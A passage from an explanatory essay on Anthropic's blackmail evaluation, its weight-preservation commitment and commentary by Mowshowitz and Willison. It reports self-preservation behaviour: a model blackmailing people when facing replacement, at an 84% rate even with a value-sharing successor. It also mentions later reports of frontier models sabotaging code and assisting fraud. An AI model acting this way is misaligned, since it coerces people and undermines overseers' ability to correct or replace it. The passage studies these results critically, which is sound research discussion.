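The test gives this policy a little support. Anthropic has not published a version in which the emails promise to keep the old model's weights, so there is no public evidence on whether such a promise would reduce the blackmail. The shared-values condition gives reason to doubt it, because the blackmail rate was still 84% when the model was told that its successor shared its values. The case for keeping the weights does not depend on the test, since researchers and some users also want access to old models. Even Simon Willison, who dismissed the talk of model welfare as science fiction, fully supported archiving the weights.

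In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Willison's reaction and praised the commitments, but objected to how Anthropic described the test. Anthropic had written that when the model had no other options, its "aversion to shutdown drove it to engage in concerning misaligned behaviors". Mowshowitz thought this "could be qualified a bit" on how willing the model was to act badly even in extreme circumstances, though he accepted that it could happen.

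He is right that the sentence needs qualifying, but the model was very willing in the blackmail scenario. The more important omissions are that the result came from a small cluster of scenarios and that the system prompt included an instruction to think about its goals. The sentence also presents "aversion to shutdown" as an established motive, when the model may have been continuing a familiar kind of story or responding to that instruction. The card is worded more carefully, describing what the model did and under what conditions.

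Kutasov and colleagues reported in 2026 that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone in the separate June 2025 evaluation. They attribute the blackmail by earlier models to gaps in safety training. However, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, describes four other failures in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.
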